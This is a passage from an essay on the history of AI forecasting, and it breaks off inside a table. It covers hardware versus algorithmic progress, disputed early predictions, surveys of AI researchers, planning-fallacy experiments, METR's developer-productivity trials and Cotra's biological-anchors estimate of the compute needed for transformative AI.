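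Even this comparison overstates what programmers could have done in the 1960s, because much of the improvement in method depended on better hardware. Stockfish's developers found many of its improvements by having different versions play one another millions of times on fast computers.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace also compared gains from hardware with gains from better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs use. She studied logical satisfiability problems, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware made a task a thousand times faster, better algorithms typically made it another 30 to 1,000 times faster. Her data were noisy, and she could include only fields with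 records of steady improvement, which excluded problems such as common sense, on which nobody had made measurable progress.

### Reading digits in 1966

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from envelopes. The network had 9,760 adjustable numbers, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a Sun workstation. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt it in 2022 and trained his copy in about 90 seconds on a laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster. The copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or about 4%.

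He then applied methods developed since 1989, without enlarging the network or adding training images. The errors fell from 82 to 32. Adding more training images reduced them a little further. Better methods and more data therefore helped even without a larger network, although the improved version took longer to train.

The Sun workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer would have trained the 1989 network in about a month. The PDP-6 was slower and would have needed several months, with the images stored on magnetic tape because they wouldn't fit in its memory. Laboratories would have been reluctant to give up their only computer for that long, but the run was possible. In 1966 researchers lacked a practical way to train a network with several layers, and nobody had prepared a suitable set of digits. McCarthy was right that a computer of the time could have done this task with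 a better program.

### Naming objects in 1966

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a competition to sort photographs into a thousand categories, gives the opposite result. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it, and it later became known as AlexNet. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the whole set about 90 times. Classifying one photograph takes about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations, and learning from it takes about three times as many, or 4.3 billion. The total is:

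4.3 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Two graphics processors did this in five to six days. Suppose that in July 1966, when Seymour Papert planned his summer vision project, MIT had started the same training on a computer that could do a million arithmetic operations a second. This is generous, since AI laboratories' machines managed less than 1 MIPS and many of their instructions did no arithmetic. The time needed would be:

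4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations ÷ 10⁶ operations a second = 4.6 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 15,000 years

Memory would have been another obstacle. AlexNet has about 60 million adjustable numbers, more than 900 times the number of words in the PDP-6's memory. The photographs, reduced to the size the network used, would have filled about 180 gigabytes. They would also have been hard to collect without the internet, where the ImageNet team found its pictures and paid tens of thousands of people to help label them.

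Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the best methods of 2019 could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. Even with those methods, training on the imagined 1966 computer would have taken about 340 years.

A newer study suggests that small computers benefit least from modern methods. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. With small-scale experiments and a survey of other work, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from switching to the transformer, a network design whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. Gains measured in a modern data centre are therefore a poor guide to how much the same ideas would have helped a laboratory with a 1 MIPS computer.

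This makes hardware trends useful to forecasters even when ideas matter a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts computing trends among the inputs with predictive value, since they follow from the economics of hardware.

### What hardware explains

A lack of computing power is enough to explain some of the missed dates. A 1966 laboratory could not have used AlexNet's method to teach a computer to name everyday objects, even with software written since, and the drive to the freeway probably needed at least a hundred times more computing power than Stanford had. Computers were just about adequate for reading digits, but researchers lacked a training method and data. The evidence on common sense is less clear, because the language models that now handle much of it depend on computing power, training methods and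 data.

Computing power also affected how quickly people could find the missing ideas. Someone who needs a month to train a digit reader can test twelve designs a year. Karpathy, whose training run took 90 seconds, could have tested more than 900 in a day. The faster machines Moravec called for would therefore have helped people find the better ideas McCarthy called for, though they would not have supplied the labelled pictures.

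The lack of computing power does not excuse the forecasts, because computation is part of the effort a goal takes, and the Dartmouth proposal had explicitly said that machine capacity was not the major obstacle. Papert's summer project could have used at most about 5 × 10¹² operations, even with a 1-MIPS computer running day and night for two months. Training AlexNet took almost 90,000 times as many.

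## Collections of forecasts and surveys of researchers

Most of the famous early forecasts came from a handful of people, mainly Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and Good. If their colleagues expected much slower progress, the missed dates were the mistakes of a few confident men rather than of the whole field. Collections of published forecasts and surveys of researchers offer some evidence about what the wider field expected. This section also examines two of the best-known predictions, which writers often cite as proof of what the field believed.

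### Two disputed quotations

Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that machines could do any human work within twenty years is usually quoted without the sentences that follow it. The statement was about technology. When he turned to economics, Simon expected that by 1980 people would be only "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did that work. He based this milder forecast on what he called armchair analysis.

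Comparative advantage makes the two claims compatible as long as machines are scarce. If one machine can replace either ten clerks or two bulldozer drivers, an employer will put it in the office and leave the bulldozers to people. Simon had also said in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", as Muehlhauser notes, which favours a literal reading. Quoting Simon as a technological optimist is therefore fair, but suggesting that he expected machines to do all work by 1980 is misleading.

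The evidence that Marvin Minsky made his most famous prediction is much weaker. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this timetable a little wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years".

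Minsky denied the quotation at the time and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser could not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made it up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, even though the team was changing computers during his visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

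Other mistakes in the article are easy to check. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

There are still reasons to think Minsky might have said something similar. He had a motive to disown an embarrassing prediction, and his 1967 forecast of success within a generation was also optimistic. His account of his views in 1970 is uncertain too. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing it is from 1981.

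On balance, the quotation is too unreliable to count as Minsky's forecast. In the same year, he and Papert told ARPA that they scarcely understood textures, which is hard to reconcile with predicting that a machine would be able to grease a car by 1978. The 1967 statement is better evidence of his optimism, because he published it under his own name.

### The 1972 survey

Some prominent scientists were sceptical in the early years. At the 1961 panel discussion where Minsky made his bets without a deadline, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Two years later, Claude Shannon wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever arose.

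These are only individual opinions, and the earliest known survey of researchers on human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who had taken a share of McCarthy's chess bet, reported it in 1973. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a research project that studies forecasts of AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, they answered:

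- within 20 years: 27%
- in 20 to 50 years: 32%
- in more than 50 years: 42%

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, half of the respondents expected human-level AI within about 42 years:

20 + (50 − 27) ÷ 32 × 30 ≈ 42 years, or about 2014

This is much longer than the ten years McCarthy reportedly had in mind in 1963, or the 24 years of Good's central estimate in 1970. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argued that the respondents did not seem especially optimistic, since almost three-quarters of their predictions had not yet proved wrong. That was true when she wrote it, but the 50 years ended in 2022 without a machine of this kind. About 58% of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, although most of them were less so than the famous founders.

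The 1972 survey came after Simon's deadline for chess had passed and after the official verdict against machine translation. A poll in 1960 might have found much more optimism, but no survey from that time is known. The 1972 survey also apparently did not ask how confident the respondents were, so someone who thought human-level AI was barely more likely than not within 20 years counted the same as someone who was sure of it.

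### The MIRI collection

The largest early collection of individual forecasts came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it by searching the literature, where they found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

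Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint of any range, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He published the data in *AI timeline prediction data* and invited readers to make their own estimates. The collection includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed.

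Reducing a forecast to a single year can badly misrepresent what the forecaster meant. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" into a prediction for 2229. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the method could also assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", even though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

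Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular theories about AI forecasts. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts likewise found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

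The other theory is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, which is near enough to sound important but too far away for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) were for AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) they labelled "non-expert". They also thought that 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

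These results are weaker than usually reported, because about two-thirds of the predictions were outside the 16-to-25-year range. The comparison with failed predictions is also hard to interpret. A forecast made in 2000 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group was bound to contain mainly short-range or old forecasts. There were only 15 failed predictions, so the similar pattern could easily be a coincidence.

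AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions and some other doubtful entries, and added several missing forecasts. This left 65 predictions instead of 95. The six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic, since all had a shorter span than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of this would be:

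0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

This is the best evidence in the collection that the earliest published forecasts really were different. But it rests on only six forecasts, whereas the 1972 survey collected the opinions of 67 scientists. The original collection seems to have treated that whole survey as one prediction, so a single enthusiast's article could count as much as all 67 answers.

### A misread column in the spreadsheet

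Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion was that experts predicted no differently from other people. If so, working in AI would seem to give no special insight into when it will succeed. They repeated the finding in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

The finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each prediction was made instead. In that column, the label "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a mathematical model could therefore be counted as a non-expert.

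Good, Moravec and others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and blamed a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant.

Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, divided by occupation. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

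| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict success in 10 to 25 years, though the groups are small. This may be because optimists were more likely to choose AGI research. The comparison does not show which group was more accurate.

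Muehlhauser's objection to the collection is that it draws on too few social circles. His criticism is notable because he had helped to commission it. He found that three groups made about 70% of the 65 predictions:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or knew people who did.
- 23 came from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012, with people including a mathematician, a historian and several AI researchers.

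These add up to 46, or 71% of the total of 65. Muehlhauser lists another 29 predictions as "other", but that would make the total 75. The correct number is probably 19, which fits both the total of 65 and his figure of 70%.

The collection has a large gap in the period when the founders' optimism was fading. Muehlhauser counted only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three were based on trends in computing power. In his reading he found several others that the search had missed. The collection is therefore useful for finding examples, but a poor basis for estimating what most researchers thought in a given decade.

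### Surveys since 2012

Surveys can reach people who would never publish a forecast. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors, and received 170 replies. Their paper, now available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The typical respondent gave it an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050.

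People who chose to attend a conference on general intelligence may have been unusually optimistic about it. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues instead wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex described this as a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey run in 2019, and Grace's group repeated its own in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and was first published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), then in a journal in 2025.

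| Survey | Respondents | What machines would have to do | Even chance by | Forecast span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 | Show intelligence at the adult human level | About 2014, if the middle answers were evenly spread | 42 years |
| 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 to 2050 | About 27 to 37 years |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 years |
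| 2019 | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 years |

These surveys placed human-level AI between 24 and 45 years away, so researchers as a group have not always placed it about twenty years away. The surveys also define it differently. AI Impacts warns in its account of the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) that Zhang and colleagues had changed many of the 2016 questions, including the main definition. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are easier to compare because their questions were almost identical. Their central date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

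Zhang and colleagues also asked some people from the 2016 survey the same question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. This change was not statistically significant, but several of the nearer forecasts moved earlier. For example, the 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, while those in 2019 said 2034. If researchers had based their dates for human-level AI on such steps, moving one step 25 years earlier should probably have made the final date earlier too.

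#### How wording changes the answers

The researchers asked the main question in two ways. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Others estimated the chance that it would exist after a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. In the 2019 survey, the first group's timelines were 57% shorter than the second group's. A person whose answer to the second version implied 50 years might therefore say about 21 years when asked the first.

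An even larger difference appeared in 2023 when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second achievement should not come 69 years after the first. The questionnaire asked whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them, so the gap is better seen as evidence that respondents had no settled estimate. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their 2026 review, instead explain the later date by saying that automating all labour also requires economic deployment.

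This problem makes a precise median less informative than it looks. With thousands of respondents, the median may barely change if researchers repeat the survey with a new sample, but asking a different question can change it by decades. A large sample reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that most respondents share.

### Who publishes, and what nobody asked

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not say how quickly the field would reach human-level intelligence. He suggested that sceptical researchers may simply have had less reason to write about it. A small difference in willingness to publish can greatly distort the record. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 20 expect human-level AI within twenty years and 80 expect it later. If half of the optimists publish a forecast but only one in twenty of the others does, the record will contain:

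- optimists: 20 × 0.5 = 10 forecasts
- others: 80 × 0.05 = 4 forecasts

Optimists would then account for 71% of the published forecasts, although they make up only 20% of the field.

AI Impacts checked whether the published record exaggerates optimism by comparing surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. In about half of the surveys, the predicted dates were roughly a decade later than those in the statements, and in the rest they were similar. The comparison is rough, because some of the groups contained very few people, but it suggests that the published record does exaggerate optimism somewhat. A ten-year difference would be too small to explain why the earliest forecasts were so wrong.

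Surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because people can choose not to reply. About 22% of those invited replied in 2016 and 20% in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and were cited less. They saw no sign of serious bias, but they could not check whether non-respondents would have given different forecasts.

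The surveys' main weakness as evidence about effort is that they asked for dates or probabilities. The ones that began in 2016 told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, but each respondent still had to guess how much money, labour and computation would go into it. Suppose one respondent thinks human-level AI needs another $100 billion of research and expects spending of $4 billion a year, while another thinks it needs $10 trillion and expects $400 billion a year. Both will say 25 years, though their estimates of the effort differ by a factor of a hundred.

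The 2023 questionnaire came closest to the subject by asking how much less progress there would have been in the previous decade if inputs such as researchers' effort and funding had been halved. It did not ask how much more of these inputs human-level AI would need.

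## Experiments on how people estimate effort

The surveys recorded the dates researchers gave, but not how they arrived at them. Psychologists have studied how people make such estimates for much smaller jobs, such as student essays and repairs, because they can compare each prediction with the result a few days or months later. In most of these experiments, people tended to expect to finish sooner than they did, though their errors were much smaller than those in the early AI forecasts.

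### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report funded by ARPA, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described what they called the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar past projects did. They wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for this error, even after many of their own projects have run late. Wishful thinking explains some cases, but people often underestimate time or cost even when they are penalised for it.

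Kahneman and Tversky blamed the way people use information. Someone planning a building tends to think about that building's foundations, walls and roof, and not about how long similar buildings took. Each step will probably go to plan, but the building will be finished on time only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose there are ten possible causes of delay, each independent and with a 10% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding them all is:

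0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A planner who considers these risks one at a time could reasonably dismiss each one and still finish late about two times in three. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding spare time rarely solves the problem, because people start from their original estimate and adjust it too little.

### Predictions by students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They asked the students when they would submit it, and also when they would do so if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The averages were:

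- if everything went well: 27.4 days
- best estimate: 33.9 days
- if everything went badly: 48.6 days
- actual time: 55.5 days

Only 30% of the students finished their theses by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (correlation 0.77).

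In a second experiment, 104 students each named a piece of schoolwork and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. Both kinds of task took about 1.8 times as long as predicted. On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish their schoolwork by the date they predicted, but only 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy made equally optimistic predictions, which makes it less likely that the students were only trying to look good.

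Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 7% were about past projects, and only 3% were about possible problems.

### Reminders of past projects

If people forget their past delays, reminding them should improve their predictions. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same information, worked out what it implied for the tutorial, and described how they might finish it at their usual time.

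| Group | Predicted time | Actual time | Average error, early or late | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past projects | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to the tutorial | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling past projects did not remove the students' optimistic bias. They remembered that they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but still expected to do much better this time. The bias disappeared when they applied those memories to the tutorial, but their individual predictions were no more accurate, because they now overestimated as much as they underestimated.

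The students' explanations may be part of the reason. Those who finished late were more likely than the others to blame something temporary or specific to the assignment, which gave them little reason to expect a delay next time. Similarly, in the 1969 Stanford proposal, McCarthy and colleagues blamed their slow progress on problems they could expect not to face again, and still forecast a computer-driven car within five years.

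These experiments are weaker evidence about how people estimate effort than about how they predict completion dates. A student who finished a one-hour tutorial a day late had probably started later than planned rather than misjudged the work by a day.

### The reference-class method

Kahneman and Tversky recommended that forecasters start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and find out how those cases turned out. The forecaster then estimates the outcome of the new case and moves that estimate towards the class average, moving it further the less reliable such estimates have been. If the projects are too different to compare by cost, the forecaster can compare the percentages by which they went over budget.

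For example, suppose another Waterloo student expects to submit a thesis in 40 days. The earlier students took 55.5 ÷ 33.9 = 1.64 times as long as they had predicted, so a simple correction is:

40 days × 1.64 ≈ 66 days

This is an average, so a student who needs a safe date should allow longer. The method also requires suitable past cases. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends it for projects broadly similar to earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant past data.

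### Programmers and AI tools

Software projects offer better evidence about labour, because programmers can record their hours. They also show how much familiarity matters. In his 1981 textbook, the software engineer Barry Boehm judged from experience, rather than from an experiment, that a cost estimate made before the requirements are clear could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

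*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 developers in the trial had an average of five years' experience on the software projects they maintained. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

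The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. After the trial they believed it had saved them 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, these percentages mean:

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 37 minutes |
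| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

The developers therefore underestimated how long the tasks would take with AI by a factor of about 1.6, and the outside experts by about 1.9, even though Becker and colleagues offered the experts money for accuracy. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, so anyone who used them as a reference class would have expected a speedup here too.

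The developers were much better at estimating tasks they did without AI. The published averages imply that these tasks took roughly 100 minutes each, compared with a forecast of 106. The developers had dropped 11 tasks that proved too hard, so this comparison makes their estimates look somewhat better than they were. It still suggests that experienced people can estimate familiar work well but misjudge the effect of a new tool. The developers also learned little about the tool's effect from using it, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

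Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects contributed to the slowdown, since AI helped less when they already knew what to do. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

### Later results with newer tools

AI tools improved quickly after the first trial. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The change in working time with AI was:

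- returning developers: 18% less (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more)
- new developers: 4% less (95% confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more)

Both intervals include zero, so the trial did not clearly show a gain. But the true gain was probably larger than these averages. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

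The follow-up does not overturn the first result, which concerned older tools, but it makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to AI's effect in 2026. METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that recent models probably speed developers up materially.

People's estimates of how much they gain from AI remain hard to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but thought it had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who may have had the earlier trial in mind, gave lower estimates of the added value than any other group.

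METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of developers choosing their own tasks by having all participants try to make the same AI training program run faster. Each participant used one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The pilot had no group without AI, so it compared only the two models.

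There is also evidence of the opposite error. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

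### Can the planning fallacy explain a fivefold error?

The planning fallacy alone is probably too small to explain the worst early AI forecasts. If the founders of AI had made the same average error as the Waterloo students, the chess champion Simon predicted within ten years would have arrived in about 16, but it took 40. The drive from Stanford to the freeway, predicted within five years, would have happened in about eight, but it took about 41.

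Some errors are larger. In 1957 planners expected to open the Sydney Opera House in early 1963 for $7 million. It opened in 1973, about ten years late, and cost $102 million, almost 15 times the estimate, even though the design had been scaled down. But Buehler and colleagues chose it as a famous planning disaster, not a typical project. They also note that promoters of large public works may deliberately give low estimates to win approval, and that untested technology can prove much harder than expected.

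If planners underestimate the work by a factor of 1.6 and overestimate the staff by the same factor, the errors multiply and the project takes about 2.6 times as long as planned. Selecting optimistic proposals could add to this. Errors in the steps of a project do not multiply, because the times of the steps add up. If every step takes 1.6 times as long as estimated, so does the whole project.

The experiments also involved much easier forecasts. The tasks lasted from minutes to months, and the participants had usually done similar work. Students knew that others had finished theses, and developers knew that someone could probably fix a fault in their program. In 1966 nobody had built a machine that could name everyday objects, and nobody knew which method would work or how much computing power it would need. Papert could not have corrected his summer plan by checking how long similar projects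 had taken, because hardly any existed.

The planning fallacy fits MIT's 1973 proposal better. Minsky and Papert had seven years of experience since the summer project, yet they still expected to pass each practical test within three years. An error as large as students usually make would turn three years into about five, but the coffee test took about 52 years and even then was only partly passed. Most of that delay must have other causes, such as the lack of a workable method and enough computing power.

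## Estimates of the effort needed since 2015

By 2015 researchers had far more to base an estimate on than Papert had in 1966. Neural networks had been improving steadily for several years, and researchers could count the computation used to train them. Forecasters could therefore ask how much more computation general intelligence might need, and how soon someone could pay for it.

### OpenAI's first budgets

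OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. According to OpenAI (2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million (about $140 million today). Elon Musk, another founder, wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and suggested announcing $1 billion (about $1.4 billion today). The $1 billion pledge is therefore poor evidence of what the founders thought AGI would cost. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an email published by Tech Emails.

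In early 2017 OpenAI's founders tried to calculate how much computation AGI might take, and concluded that they would need "billions of dollars per year". Even if they had meant to spend the original $100 million in a single year, this was at least a twentyfold increase. The quoted wording dates from 2024, when OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk and had a reason to show that it could not have remained a pure charity. But an email Musk wrote in December 2018 supports part of this account. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later, OpenAI announced a company that could take money from investors and pay them a limited return.

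The sums have kept growing. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and in February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The same computers also serve paying customers, so neither figure is an estimate of what AGI costs. But if only a tenth of the $600 billion went to research, that $60 billion would be more than 400 times the founders' first plan after inflation and slightly above the top of I.J. Good's 1962 range.

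### The case for a small team

Some researchers still think a small group could succeed. John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, started the company Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million. He argued that the program for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, which one person could write. In a 2023 interview with the magazine *Dallas Innovates*, he based this on the size of the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. He put the part that describes the brain at about 40 megabytes. He thought only a handful of ideas were missing, and gave a 60% chance of initial success by 2030.

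Carmack's 40 megabytes is about a third of the memory Turing wanted in 1950, but Carmack expected the work to take far less labour than Turing did. At 50 finished lines a day, a programmer would write 30,000 lines in 600 days, or about three person-years. The weak point is that DNA only sets up a brain, which then spends years learning, and a short program can likewise need an enormous amount of training. Andrej Karpathy has published a program of about 600 lines that can train a copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and much of the same method works for models that need millions of times more computation. Carmack could therefore be right about the length of the program even if AGI takes a huge amount of computation to train.

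The estimate of three person-years also leaves out the search for the right ideas. In May 2025 Carmack's group was still working on basic learning problems, using a robot that played old Atari games with a camera and a joystick. This was reasonable research for a small team, but it was not close to general intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, takes a position in between. He has cited AlexNet, which needed only two graphics processors, as evidence that researchers can test a new idea without the world's largest computer. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has a small staff but had raised about $3 billion by 2025, which suggests he expects to save more on people than on computation.

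### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the most detailed estimate of the whole task in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated the effort needed for transformative AI, meaning software with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which she took to be economic growth about ten times faster than today's. This test differs from the one for HLMI, though software that could do nearly all intellectual work would probably pass it.

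Cotra started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, roughly ten times Moravec's figure from 1998. She allowed for a machine that used its computation less efficiently than a brain, and settled on about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience.

The next step was to estimate what it would take to train such a machine:

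training computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The time per example depends on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that designs experiments might have to wait for hours or days. Cotra's middle estimate for the number of examples was about 22 trillion. With that number, the totals are:

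| Time per example | Training computation | Multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | About 700,000 |
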